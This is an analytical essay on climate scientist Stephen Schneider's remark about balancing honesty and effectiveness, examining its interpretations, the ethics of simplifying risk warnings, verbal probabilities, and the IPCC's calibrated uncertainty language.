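They can also argue that by "honest" he meant something like "complete". A commenter called soubzriquet thought the balance was between accuracy and detail, in which a summary loses detail but stays accurate. Schneider's book of the same month supports this reading, because in it he set effectiveness against "full disclosure". Another commenter, Marc, gave an example from his work building theoretical models of the Sun. Other researchers had reinterpreted the data on the Sun's composition and claimed that it contained far less oxygen and neon than astronomers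 had thought. In his papers, Marc wrote that either the new figures were wrong or the solar interior needed new physics. He would tell a reporter that the figures were simply incorrect, "because that is the bottom line".

Marc offered this as an example of harmless simplification, and he may well have believed what he would have told the reporter. But he would also have omitted the possibility of new physics, which his papers left open. Sentence 6 has the same weakness, because "any doubts we might have" covers more than technical detail.

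His conduct is better evidence. He had published lower estimates for nuclear winter, and had told Congress that talk of a climate catastrophe ending all life was unwarranted. Shortly before he died in 2010, he faced a sceptical audience on the Australian television programme *Insight*. In the transcript that Curry reproduces, he says it would be irresponsible to leave out either the better cases or the worst ones. He adds that he wouldn't take "10% risks" with the planet's life-support system, and says that this reflects his own values. Curry thought he came across very well, but she also said that "the kind of tactics" he and others had used in the 1980s and early 1990s had provoked sceptics to organise. She did not give an example of a claim he had exaggerated. He therefore probably didn't mean to recommend deceit, but the word "balance" still implies a trade-off between being effective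 and being honest.

Some of Schneider's defenders did not help his case, because they argued that exaggeration, or at least making a fuss, is acceptable, and he always denied that he had recommended exaggeration. Emerson argued that anyone working in both science and politics will necessarily produce some writing that is "scientifically exaggerated but politically effective". The journalist Andrew Brown thought that making a fuss was justified if it moved the public closer to the truth, because people who know nothing about a subject assume that everything is fine.

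### The editorial as a test

*The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* is the best evidence of what he meant, because he published it a year before the interview, when he had no accusation to answer. He also wrote it for other researchers, so he could have used it to advise his colleagues to exaggerate if he had wanted to.

He did nearly the opposite. He complained about that summer's exaggerated news stories even though they helped the cause he believed in, and he worried that scientists would lose credibility. He said he liked his favourite metaphor, loaded dice, because it made clear that one summer couldn't show whether the climate had changed, just as one throw can't show whether dice are loaded. He wanted language that would convey how serious scientists thought the problem was and "at the same time" express their scepticism, which fairly describes "being both" a year before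 he used the phrase.

The editorial also contains the sentence that best supports his critics, in which he wrote that the issue involved "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values". He had just named the two conflicting things as being effective and being honest, so it is hard to see how the trade-offs could exclude honesty. He asked for metaphors that would not do "too much damage" to the complexity of the science, which implies that he would accept some damage. His defenders also cannot dismiss "balance" as loose talk in an interview, because he had already used the word in print, in a journal he edited.

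The compromises he was prepared to make were fairly modest, though. The editorial mentions leaving out caveats and losing complexity, but it has nothing about frightening people or offering "scary scenarios". In 2003 he told Bunting that the sentence with that phrase was a tongue-in-cheek caricature. That may be true of the word "scary", but he can't have been joking about the caveats, because he makes the same point seriously in the editorial.

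### What he said it meant in 1996

In his reply to Simon, Schneider explained "being honest" and "being effective" in a way that differs from both earlier statements.

| Statement | Being honest | Being effective | Source of the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 editorial | Stating caveats and uncertainties | Influencing the public through the media | Short television spots leave no time for hedging |
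| 1989 interview | Telling the whole truth, with all the doubts | Winning broad support for reducing the risk | Coverage requires drama and little mention of doubts |
| 1996 reply | Covering all the caveats in depth | Presenting all the plausible threats | Nobody gets enough time for either |

Schneider's account of honesty hardly changed, but his account of effectiveness did. In 1988 and 1989 he meant having an effect on an audience, whereas in 1996 he meant being thorough by giving the audience a full list of dangers. If effectiveness means thoroughness, a scientist with an hour to fill could be both honest and effective, and the bind would disappear. If it means having an effect, the bind might remain however much time the scientist had, because listeners who heard every doubt might be less willing to act.

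The 1996 meaning fits sentence 8 well enough, since a scientist with twenty seconds has to divide them between threats and caveats. But it doesn't fit the sentences before it, where the aim is to "capture the public's imagination". Scientists don't make "simplified, dramatic statements" to get through a complete list of threats. The gloss changes the original meaning in Schneider's favour by recasting a conflict between informing people and moving them as a shortage of airtime.

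Schneider probably didn't invent this interpretation for the occasion. In the early 1980s he had told Al Gore that experts could list the possibilities and the uncertainties, and he said much the same on *Insight* in 2010, when he included good outcomes as well as threats. He seems to have read his general view of a scientist's job into a sentence that said something else.

### Damage to his own side

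LaBonne's practical complaint was that Schneider had got "the worst of both worlds" by appearing to compromise on accuracy and giving his opponents ammunition without advancing his cause. CKR, another commenter who claimed to be a scientist, said that scientists could explain science simply and honestly if they put in a lot of work, and that using Schneider's approach was wrong and announcing it was worse. One of ClimateSight's readers, who thought the evidence justified significant changes in how people live and do business, still read the full text as an open endorsement of scare tactics. Another wrote that the public listens to scientists because it assumes they are bound by the ethics of science, and that it has no special interest in their political goals.

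Emerson found it odd that people wanted Schneider to be purer and also less frank about the pressures on him. This is a fair reply to critics who objected to Schneider admitting those pressures, but not to LaBonne, who would have been content with the admission if Schneider had added that scientists must resist them.

Even Gavin Schmidt, a NASA climate scientist who admired Schneider, thought the ending of the passage should be changed. In December 2013 he gave a lecture named after Schneider at the American Geophysical Union. *Gavin Schmidt … Speaking up and Speaking Out* (Lieberman, 2013) reports that Schmidt showed clips of Schneider's talks, and describes Schneider as someone who often spoke out against dishonesty in public life. Schmidt also proposed an amendment to the lines about the bind, the balance and the hope (Curry, 2013). In his abstract, reprinted on the blog HotWhopper (2013),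 he said he would discuss the importance of honesty "and how this can be effective". If being honest is itself a way to be effective, a scientist has much less need to balance the two.

Quiggin called the full remark "unexceptional". He thought that the people who cut it, believing they were exposing a dangerous scaremonger, had done what they accused Schneider of doing. But their hypocrisy doesn't clear Schneider. Slocum called the doctoring unethical but thought the original was bad enough without it.

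Quiggin's comparison is also a problem for Schneider's 1996 explanation. Simon had the back page of a newsletter and Furedi had 1,800 words, so a shortage of time or space can't explain why they left out the last sentence, which is six words long.

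## When does simplifying a warning become dishonest?

Schneider's "double ethical bind" lumps together several reasons for dropping a caveat. A scientist on television has too little time, deals with editors who prefer drama, and wants to persuade people that a danger is real. Schneider felt all three pressures at once in the summer of 1988, but only the wish to persuade can give a scientist a reason to want the audience to believe something false.

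### Time, drama and the wish to persuade

A scientist with little time to speak can't explain everything, but still has no reason to choose a misleading sentence over an accurate one of the same length. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, who study how people understand climate risks, expect the same message to be truthful, brief, relevant, clear and tested on an audience.

Editors can do more damage, because they can punish scientists for being accurate. In the *Insight* broadcast that Curry reproduced, Schneider said that a scientist may speak "in a bell curve", allowing some chance of a nasty outcome and some chance of a good one, and still end up in a box marked "end of the world". If a producer does that to an accurate interview, the producer, not the scientist, has misled the audience. Scientists share the blame if they anticipate the cut and supply the drama themselves. They could refuse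 and lose the slot, but that is harder for those who badly want to be heard.

Wanting to persuade people is often harmless too, since an accurate account of a danger may worry them enough to act. It becomes a problem when the scientist suspects that an accurate account won't be enough. Suppose she thinks a disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and that the public would ignore a 10% risk but act on a 50% one. To be effective, she would need people to believe something she thinks is false, and an extra hour of airtime would not change that.

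This supports much of Curry's claim that the bind exists only for advocates, since a neutral researcher who runs out of time has no motive to mislead anyone. The claim is slightly too narrow, though, because people who aren't advocates can also want the public to hold a convenient belief. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman gives an example in *Misoversimplification* (2012). After the first American case of mad cow disease, in December 2003, the US Department of Agriculture knew that the disease was not a widespread threat to people. Officials feared that the plain facts would suggest it was, so they misled the public about several of them, mostly without quite lying. Sandman and his colleague Jody Lanard called this "misleading toward the truth".

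### From simplifying to lying

In March 1958 Warren Weaver, a pioneer of communication theory, proposed in the journal *Science* that scientists should judge a popular statement by its effect on the audience, not by an expert's standards. He called this test "communicative accuracy". A statement passes if it brings people closer to a correct understanding and its inaccuracies don't block their further progress towards the truth. Sandman, who revived the test, illustrates it with an imaginary chemical. Nine studies have found that it doesn't cause leukaemia and one has found that it does. His example can be extended slightly to distinguish four things a speaker might do, listed here from least to most dishonest.

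1. Simplifying means dropping detail while leaving the listener's belief right as far as it goes. The speaker says that nine studies out of ten found no link, and describes only two of them.
2. Selective emphasis means giving most of the room to truths that favour one conclusion while keeping the others in view. The speaker spends five minutes on the nine studies and one sentence on the tenth.
3. Misleading omission means saying only true things while leaving out what the listener needs to avoid a false belief. The speaker never mentions the tenth study, and the audience concludes that researchers all agree.
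4. Making a false statement, in the sense that matters here, means saying something one believes to be untrue, for instance that no study has ever found a link.

Simplifying a warning isn't dishonest, but selective emphasis is harder to judge. *'Sneaky' Persuasion in Public Health Risk Communication*, an ethics paper, defines persuasion as giving reasons selectively, in a way that distorts the picture provided by the total evidence. By that definition, all persuasion distorts a little, and it becomes manipulative to the extent that it works through the listener's mistakes instead of through the reasons. How much selective emphasis misleads depends largely on what the audience expects. Jurors know that a defence lawyer will emphasise one side and can allow for it, but television viewers may well assume that a scientist is presenting both sides, in which case the same emphasis will mislead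 them more.

The campaign against polio has both omitted and falsely denied a risk of the oral vaccine. The vaccine prevents far more polio than it causes, but very occasionally it gives a child the disease. In 1982 the World Health Organization put the risk at less than one case per million children. In 2005 many Indonesian parents were refusing the vaccine after reports that a few vaccinated children had died or gone to hospital. David Heymann of the WHO replied that 2,000 children die in Indonesia every day, so some would naturally die after a vaccination. This was true, but it steered parents away from the fact that the vaccine can cause polio. A 2011 training manual for the same global campaign told supervisors and monitors to memorise the answer "No, there are no side effects".

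Parents who heard either reply would have formed much the same false belief, so the ranking is a poor guide to harm. But a parent who pressed Heymann might still have learned the truth from him, whereas the manual supplied a false answer to the direct question.

A simplified warning can mislead readers even with a caveat. In three documents published in May 2012, the WHO said that H5N1 bird flu killed about 60% of the people who caught it. The figure covered only laboratory-confirmed cases, and mild cases seldom reach a laboratory, so the real death rate was probably lower. Sandman argued that adding "laboratory-confirmed" would have made the documents technically more honest but still misleading, because most readers would not have known why the words mattered or that experts disputed the number.

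### A one-in-ten danger in twenty seconds

Suppose a scientist believes a coming change has a 10% chance of being severe, a 60% chance of being moderate and a 30% chance of being mild. These probabilities are subjective, meaning they express how strongly she expects each outcome and rest partly on judgement. She has twenty seconds on television. The table compares four things she could say.

| Statement | What a listener would probably believe | Kind of act |
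|---|---|---|
| "It will be severe" | A severe outcome is almost certain | False statement |
| "It could be severe" | A severe outcome is quite likely | Misleading omission, for many listeners |
| "There is a one in ten chance that it will be severe" | The right odds of a severe outcome, but perhaps that all will be well otherwise | Simplifying, with a gap |
| "We do not know" | Scientists have no idea, or there is nothing to worry about | Misleading omission |

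If she says "it will be severe", she is claiming something she thinks is 90% likely to be wrong. A severe outcome would make her look prescient, but she still wouldn't have believed what she said.

Speakers and listeners seem to use words like "could" differently, so even a true and careful warning such as "It could be severe" may mislead. Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková, in *Verbal Probabilities*, asked people about laptop batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. Speakers called the low values "certain" and kept "possible" for the highest ones, which were unlikely. But Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, found that people who are told what *can* happen think it is probable. So a scientist may say "could" because she has an extreme case in mind, while her listener thinks she is describing a probable one.

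Professionals have the same trouble. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When one of them, Sherman Kent, asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A television viewer who thought a severe outcome with a 10% probability was impossible might put it at 50% after hearing that it "could" happen. His estimate would go from 10 percentage points too low to 40 too high, so the statement fails Weaver's test even though it is true.

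"One in ten" is quick to say, so brevity alone doesn't force the scientist to leave out the odds. But the phrase doesn't describe the other 90%, and a listener may assume that nothing much will happen otherwise, when the scientist sees a 70% chance of at least a moderate outcome. She also has to say what she means by "severe". People have a fair idea of what a 70% chance of rain means, but many don't know whether the figure refers to the time, the area or the chance of any rain at all.

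If she says only "We do not know," she withholds her estimates from the audience. She thinks the worst outcome has a 10 percent chance and a mild one has a 30 percent chance. Her statement sounds the most modest, and it is true in that she doesn't know which outcome will happen, but people who equate honesty with hedging tend to overlook this kind of omission.

She could do better than any of the four by saying, "It may turn out mild and will probably be moderate, but I think there is about a one in ten chance that it will be severe, and I wouldn't take that risk." Those 32 words take about thirteen seconds to say. They cover all three outcomes, present the number as her own judgement, and separate the odds from her opinion about them. If an editor keeps only the middle, viewers still hear the right odds for the severe case.

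She might also reasonably spend most of her time on the severe case, as long as she gives the odds. Suppose a severe outcome would do twenty times as much harm as a moderate one, and a mild one would do hardly any. The severe case then contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2 units to the expected harm and the moderate case 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so about three-quarters of the expected harm comes from the least likely outcome.

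Something very similar happened with bird flu. In October 2005, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and three colleagues asked two groups of experts how likely the virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that most public health experts said around 10%, while technology experts, "as smart a lay audience as one could imagine", gave higher figures. The technology experts had probably seen how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the odds must be high. They could not have corrected themselves from the news, because none of the coverage gave the probability. A 10% chance was already alarming, since the experts expected about 15% of patients to die.

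Some experts dislike giving such numbers because a figure like 10% looks more precise than their knowledge. The article counters that people who don't get a number have to guess one, and that experts whose concern seemed to imply a 70% chance will look like alarmists when nothing happens.

### Should scientists persuade people at all?

Writing about climate change in 2007, Fischhoff argued that scientists should not try to persuade the public of anything, according to Lamb and Lane's *Aristotle on the Ethics of Communicating Climate Change* (2016). In his view, persuasion follows the norms of politics, where people play down uncertainties and use evidence selectively, and it turns scientists into "peddlers rather than arbiters of truth". Scientists who only inform the public lose the motive to say "could" instead of "one in ten".

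Publishing the facts is still not enough. *Communicating Uncertainty* advises experts to test a message by asking a few non-experts to paraphrase it. In a later article on behavioural research and climate, Fischhoff faulted climate scientists for assuming that facts would speak for themselves, and wrote that their early messages "overcomplicated the problem and oversimplified the solution". He credited Schneider as one of the few organisers who had invited behavioural scientists to help, at the end of the 1970s. Many practitioners disagree with Fischhoff about persuasion. *Risk Perception and Communication, Plugged-In*, a review of fifty years of work in the field, reports that they and their funders still tend to see their job as correcting the public or steering it towards a particular outcome.

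The drawback of Fischhoff's rule is that other people will keep trying to persuade. Schneider made the same point in 1988 about colleagues who avoided the media. And when a scientist chooses to give an interview about a danger, that choice will itself influence some listeners, however neutrally she talks.

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. would allow scientists to advocate policies but wants them to be clear about when they are doing it. He calls a scientist who uses science to narrow the choice of policies to a favourite an "issue advocate", and one who sets out a range of policies and their likely effects for others to choose from an "honest broker". He considers both roles legitimate, but objects to scientists who argue for a policy while pretending only to report the evidence. In *When Scientists Politicize Science* (2006), he complained that people on opposite sides of environmental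 disputes kept claiming that science compelled their own policy, and that more and more scientists were joining in.

Pielke's demand for openness matches the duty in Schneider's editorial to declare one's values. But the honest broker model suits an advisory committee better than a television guest, who has no time to go through several policies and has usually come to explain how bad things could get, a question that comes before policy. An honest broker still has to decide what to say about the 10%.

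*Beyond advocacy* (Garrard and colleagues, 2016) rejects the choice between broker and advocate. It argues that the choice rests on the false idea that advocacy involves values and science doesn't, and that guidelines built on this idea frighten scientists away from public debate by setting impossible standards. Other writers on climate communication have replaced the two roles with a continuum from science to advocacy, and suggest that scientists study the evidence about communication, examine their own motives and choose a place on it. A continuum is more realistic than two roles, but if the scientific end stands for honesty and the other for effectiveness, anyone who moves towards advocacy seems to be giving up some honesty. It is better to treat how hard people push for a policy and how truthfully they describe the evidence as separate scales, because a scientist who says "one in ten,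 and I wouldn't take that risk" is advocating without misleading anyone.

Lamb and Lane reach a similar conclusion through Aristotle. They think Fischhoff has confused persuasion with manipulation, a mistake they trace to Plato's attack on rhetoric as flattery. Aristotle held that the purpose of rhetoric is to help an audience judge what to do. A speaker may use argument, show good character and arouse emotion, as long as the emotion is connected to the facts. Appeals from outside the subject are manipulative because they interfere with the listener's judgement. Aristotle also argued against abandoning rhetoric, because the enemies of truth will certainly use it.

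Lamb and Lane prefer this account to a test by the political theorist Robert Goodin, who said that manipulation is deceptive and goes against what its target would have wanted. They imagine Carolyn, who knows nothing about climate change and would oppose a petrol tax. Once someone explains the subject to her, her earlier wishes become a poor guide, because new information is supposed to change what people want. Lamb and Lane would instead ask whether the speaker left her able to make up her own mind.

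They admit that Aristotle draws no simple line between acceptable and manipulative rhetoric, and they leave it to audiences, who get to know a speaker over time, to draw one. This works for tone and emotion, which anyone can hear, but it works badly for misleading omissions, because listeners can't judge a speaker for leaving out something they have never heard of. They may find out years later, as some readers of the WHO's 60% figure presumably did.

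Their advice is to avoid soundbites and talk to civic groups, local councils and congregations, where people have a stake in the decision and time to answer back. They cite government delegates negotiating a climate report, who agreed more widely on a section they had four days to discuss than on later ones they had to rush. The advice would ease two of the pressures on Schneider, but a scientist who followed it would reach far fewer people. Matching the 50 million Americans who might see one television spot would take 250,000 meetings of 200 people.

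### Can misleading people ever be right?

Keohane, Lane and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty*, start from a problem close to Schneider's. Scientists have to make their knowledge usable to others and stay honest about how uncertain it is. Their main case is an omission made out of caution. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published sea-level projections that left out possible faster ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica because nobody could estimate it well. Readers could therefore easily underestimate the danger. Keohane and colleagues want scientists to base such choices on the principles of honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about the process and a statement of the remaining uncertainty. They allow trade-offs among some of these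 principles, so a scientist can give up precision, for example, without giving up honesty. This makes their advice more specific than Schneider's single "balance".

The philosopher Stephen John argues in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* that scientists have no basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He thinks communication should leave people who can't check the science with true beliefs, and openness about how scientists work may not help. He compares such openness to publicising what goes on inside a sausage factory, which doesn't necessarily sell sausages. Instead of the usual virtues, he proposes a ban on "wishful speaking", which roughly means making a claim because of the good it would do.

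Moore (2018) replied with a survey from 1961, in which about 90% of American doctors said they would not tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared that patients would kill themselves, although they had no good evidence for it. Moore's point is that everyone worries about the public not trusting experts, while experts often don't trust the public. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's view, as a paternalism that would permit even lying to keep up trust in science. And Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust erodes once people suspect that somebody is withholding information "for their own good". (How far admitting doubt really affects trust is a question for experiments.)

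John argues convincingly that scientists don't owe the public every draft and quarrel, so Schneider's "all the doubts" was too much to ask. But his argument for leaving out how scientists reached a conclusion is much weaker when applied to how likely the conclusion is. He is also stricter than his critics suggest. Under his rule against wishful speaking, it is wrong for a scientist to say "it will be severe" because she thinks people need a fright. Even "could" would be wrong if she chose the word for that reason.

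Supporters of an exception might point to emergencies. Desmond, writing about COVID-19, describes a dilemma between giving the public something to act on and being transparent. Playing down the uncertainty may get people to change their behaviour, but it causes problems for the expert if the statement turns out to be wrong. Sandman objects to "misleading toward the truth" even when the expert is right. He argues that people who find out they were misled have great difficulty believing even the true thing, because they assume the hidden facts must be damning. He admits he can't prove this happened with the polio vaccine.

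Sandman is more lenient towards warnings than towards reassurance. He says people forgive those who err on the alarming side, because a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire is a disaster, while a false alarm is only a nuisance. His mildest example of a misleading warning is a television advertisement that urged the relatives of babies to get vaccinated against whooping cough. It said that up to 80% of infected infants catch the disease from their families, and added in small type "when a source was identified". In the study behind the claim, researchers had failed to find a source for between 22% and 52% of the infants. If the figure was 52%, 80% of the traced cases would be less than 40% of all cases.

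He still advises against such advertisements, and the comparison with smoke alarms is weaker than it looks. Smoke alarm owners can allow for false alarms because they know burnt toast will cause them, but viewers can't allow for a particular scientist's "could" because they don't know how often it means one in ten.

### Playing by the media's rules

Like nearly everyone in this dispute, Schneider asked how an individual scientist should behave. Chris Russill thought this was the main limit of Schneider's approach. In the passages that Curry quotes, Russill calls the advice "a coping strategy for difficult circumstances" and not a thorough rethinking of how to share urgent and uncertain knowledge. He suggests that Schneider might have helped to entrench practices that somebody ought to challenge by teaching scientists to fit in with journalists' habits.

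This criticism is fair about the *Discover* interview, where Schneider treated the demand for drama as fixed. It is less fair about his later work, where he asked journalists to weigh how credible each side was instead of giving both the same space. Someone with an interview tomorrow also still needs a way to cope with the demand for drama. Curry similarly complained that Schneider assumed scientists must go through the mainstream media when they could use blogs, as she did, but scientists did not have that option in 1988.

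Russill, drawing on the sociologist Brian Wynne, also worried that Schneider's way of handling uncertainty would extend scientists' authority into questions that ordinary people should judge for themselves. One such question is whether a 10% chance of disaster is worth an expensive precaution. A scientist who turns "one in ten" into "it will be severe" has answered that question for the audience, who will not know there was anything to decide.

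## What did Schneider propose in place of a formula?

Schneider insisted that no formula could solve the double ethical bind, but he had practical advice for scientists who give interviews. He told them to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to back up each soundbite with longer writing that included the caveats. He also advised them to separate questions of fact from questions of policy, declare their own values, and say which of their probabilities were judgements. In *Written Testimony* (2010), prepared for a committee of the US House of Representatives two months before he died, Schneider called the bind "not unbridgeable".

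### Loaded dice and bad salmon

*The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* compares a region's climate to a pair of loaded dice with 120 faces between them instead of the usual 12. Each face stands for a kind of weather, such as a warm or dry month, and the region's long-term climate record gives the odds of rolling it. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones. If the models that predicted drying in the middle of continents were right, some wet faces would also become dry ones.

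Schneider didn't say how many faces would change. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 120 faces mean a hot summer on fair dice and 60 on loaded ones, and that each summer is an independent throw. A hot summer is then 60/40, or 1.5, times as likely with loaded dice as with fair ones, so seeing one multiplies the odds that the dice are loaded by 1.5. A person who began with even odds would now put the chance of loaded dice at 1.5/2.5, or 60%. Five hot summers in a row would multiply the original odds by 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and raise the chance to about 88%.

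So one hot summer is weak evidence that the dice are loaded, and a summer that isn't hot is even weaker evidence that they aren't. Fair dice have 80 faces that aren't hot and loaded dice have 60, so such a summer multiplies the odds of loading by 0.75, lowering the chance that the dice are loaded from 50% to about 43%. People who understood this in 1988 would have had no reason to lose interest if the next summer had been cold.

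The run of five hot summers makes the loading look easier to detect than it is, because even these loaded dice would produce such a run only once in 32 tries. They would more typically give 25 hot summers in 50, which multiplies the odds that they are loaded by (1.5 × 0.75)²⁵, or about 19, and brings the chance to 95%. Someone who watched only one region's summers would need about half a century to become that sure. Climatologists have much better evidence, including global temperatures and the physics of heat-trapping gases, but the arithmetic supports Schneider's remark that one "has to wait awhile".

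The dice convey doubt better than urgency, since they show whether the climate is changing but not how much harm the change will do. To convey the harm, Schneider used another metaphor, which makes a 10% risk feel alarming without exaggerating it. Schneider (2006), in *Climate Change*, described people asking him how he could want to slow the burning of fossil fuels for a mere 10% chance of catastrophe. He asked them whether they would eat salmon that had a 10% chance of carrying salmonella.

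The salmon analogy also assumes that the danger is easy to avoid, because a diner can order something else. Schneider thought emissions could be cut at little cost. He and the physicist Christian Azar had calculated that even a very costly programme would delay the world's growth in income by only about two years over a century. But someone who doubted that calculation could accept his 10% figure and still reject the analogy.

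Curry thought metaphors would do little to help technically minded critics understand, and suspected that Schneider really wanted political support. That charge fits his salmon metaphor better than his dice metaphor, which he used to tell the public that the summer of 1988 proved nothing.

### Where to put the caveats

No metaphor can include every caveat, so Schneider wanted scientists to publish at several levels of detail. In a Stanford press release, *Mass media often failing in its coverage of global warming* (2009), he said that scientists need an "elevator statement" because people won't listen to them otherwise, and that they should back it up with websites, articles and books that give the full story. In his testimony, the first level is soundbites on the evening news, which put a finding on the agenda. Next come short articles in magazines such as *Scientific American* and detailed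 websites, and then full-length books for the small part of the public that wants to know how the science developed. He admitted that this was "very time-consuming".

He also thought scientists arranged their material badly at every level. Because they are trained to disclose everything, they open with the caveats and "bury our leads", as he put it, so an impatient listener may never reach the conclusion.

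He followed his own advice. Stanford University still hosts his website, which has sections called "What Are the Odds?" and "Mediarology", the second named after his essay. The site presents "Mediarology" as a guide to judging the credibility of climate reporting, so he meant it for readers of the news as well as the people quoted in it. Chris Russill's summary of Schneider's advice, which Curry reproduces, adds rules for interviews. Scientists should talk to the media often or not at all, because it takes practice and their reputations are at stake. They should begin with what most researchers accept before discussing disagreements, and they should explain how researchers reached a conclusion instead of just announcing it. Curry "totally" agreed with the advice about a range of publications and about explaining the process, and remarked that the IPCC should try explaining its process sometime.

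The history of the *Discover* remark is a fair test of the layered approach, and the results are mixed. Schneider had more careful versions of the same thought in print from the start, but hardly anyone who repeated the remark looked for them. The longer texts help the few who check, as the student behind ClimateSight did. Most people who hear a soundbite will never read the longer texts, so the soundbite has to be accurate by itself.

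### Facts, values and judgements

In his 1996 reply to Simon, Schneider distinguished three questions a scientist might address about a danger. "What can happen?" and "What are the odds?" are scientific, but "what to do" is a choice about values, and he wanted scientists to say this explicitly to their audiences.

Schneider used this method in his testimony. He put the chance of "really significant trouble" from climate change at better than 50%, and the chance of "absolutely catastrophic trouble" at perhaps 10–20%. He then said that continuing on the present course was a gamble "not remotely worth taking", but introduced this opinion with "For me", so a listener could accept the odds and still disagree about whether the gamble was worth taking.

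Schneider used two terms from statistics to explain why the odds alone can't settle whether to act on a forecast. A society makes a Type I error if it acts on a forecast that proves false, and a Type II error if it ignores one that proves true. Evidence can show how likely each error is, but people have to decide which they would rather risk. He thought scientists generally fear Type I errors because they don't want the blame for a false alarm. His disagreement with Landsberg in 1976 was also about which error to risk.

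Schneider did not always keep the questions separate. In the 2006 paper he asked what "rational person or society" would run such a risk, as though anyone who weighed it differently were irrational. Words such as "catastrophic" also mix a prediction with a judgment about it. He did better with a graph in the same paper, where he shaded all warming above 3.5°C as highly dangerous. He said he had chosen that threshold himself and gave his reasons, so readers who disagreed could choose another. He added that he thought there were considerable risks well below 3.5°C.

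Declaring his values had a similar purpose. When he wrote that "in my personal value frame" some climate policies were already decades late, a reader with other values knew which part of the sentence to question. He expected the same of his opponents. According to Russill, he wanted scientists to treat climate scepticism as a policy position that rested on values. That is reasonable when a critic's real objection is to regulation, but it can also let scientists avoid a technical question. Curry complained that the sceptics had wanted to discuss science and uncertainty while Schneider and his allies wanted to discuss policy.

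Schneider's last piece of advice concerned the odds. He held that any probability for the climate of 2100 must be partly subjective, however much data goes into it. An objective probability comes from counting, as with dice, coins or cards, and nobody can count what has not happened yet. In 2010, for example, he gave a roughly even chance that the sea would eventually rise by several metres. His evidence was that about 125,000 years ago, when the Earth was a degree or two warmer, the sea stood four to six metres higher. But changes in the Earth's orbit had caused that earlier warming, so he had to judge how far the comparison held.

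The dice calculation contains both kinds of probability. The factor of 1.5 comes from counting faces, but the even starting odds were only an assumption. A doubter who started at 10% would reach about 46% after five hot summers, not 88%. Schneider said that revising an initial belief in this way, as evidence arrives, was the only way to make predictions about the climate. If speakers say which of their numbers are judgements, listeners know which ones they might reasonably replace with their own.

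### Putting numbers on words

Schneider tried this on a much larger scale in the IPCC. In 1996 he convened a meeting of about two dozen of the panel's lead authors and some decision analysts, who specialize in making choices under uncertainty. He and Richard Moss then drafted guidance for the panel's third assessment, published in 2000. It introduced calibrated language, fixed terms that each stand for a stated range of probability. "Very high confidence" meant a chance above 95%, "high" above two-thirds, "medium" between one-third and two-thirds, "low" below one-third and "very low" below 5%. Authors could also describe the state of the evidence as "well established", "established but incomplete", "competing explanations" or "speculative".

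Some scientists refused to put numbers on things they had not measured, and others misunderstood the confidence scale. Schneider read 2,000 pages of drafts, and he and Moss earned the nickname "the uncertainty cops". When authors wrote that uncertainties prevented them from being "definitive", he asked them what the probability of a "definitive" was. One draft gave "medium confidence" to a warming of between one and five degrees. Its authors were nearly certain that the answer lay within that range, but they felt unsure because they couldn't say where. Schneider had them express low confidence in any forecast precise to half a degree and high confidence in the whole range.

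He lost a bigger argument, over whether the assessment should attach probabilities to its warming projections. It was published in 2001 and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, without giving the likelihood of any part of that range. Scientific American's *Climate of Uncertainty* explained that the figures looked like an error bar but were "a grab bag of model results". Schneider told the magazine that he was "very worried about chicanery", since one side could quote the bottom of the range and the other side the top. He repeated the complaint in *Climatic Change* in 2002, and in 2006 he was still calling it "longstanding".

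The range was so wide partly because it combined different climate models with different stories about how people would live. In one story the world grew rich by burning fossil fuels, and in another it shared its wealth and used clean technology. The scenario writers called them "equally sound" and would not say which was more likely, because they thought nobody could know the future of society. Schneider found this "ridiculous". He said he had asked thousands of people at his lectures to raise their hands for the more probable of the two stories, and no more than half a dozen had chosen the egalitarian one. That was a poor survey, since he had described the choice as sharing against greed. His better argument was that politicians have to rank global warming against housing, health and security, and will have to guess what scientists think if the scientists won't give odds.

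He also showed, by accident, how easy it is to get such odds wrong. In the 2006 paper he combined the fossil-fuel scenario with a level of climate sensitivity that had only a 10% chance of being reached or exceeded. He guessed that the chance of both was at least 1% and might exceed 10%. It can't exceed 10%, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Readers can catch this mistake only because he gave a number, and they couldn't have checked a statement that extreme warming was "possible".

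The panel has revised its rules several times, including in guidance notes for the fourth assessment (IPCC, 2005) and again in 2010. Authors now use "likely" and related terms for probabilities, and describe their confidence only in words, based on the quality and agreement of the evidence. The panel has also addressed about half of Schneider's complaint. Its 2021 report on the physical science gives a "very likely" range of warming in the last two decades of the century for each main scenario, from 1.0–1.8°C for the lowest emissions to 3.3–5.7°C for the highest. It still doesn't estimate how likely the scenarios are.

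### What readers make of the words

Calibrated language works only if readers understand its terms as the authors intended. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested this on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read 13 sentences adapted from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, they gave the probability they thought the authors had in mind, then the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also look up the panel's definitions. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term.

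The table shows how many people in the first two groups gave a range that lay entirely within the panel's own.

| Term | Panel's meaning | Sentences only | With definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 7.7% | 16.4% |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | 40.0% | 41.8% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 9.2% | 23.9% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 4.6% | 7.5% |

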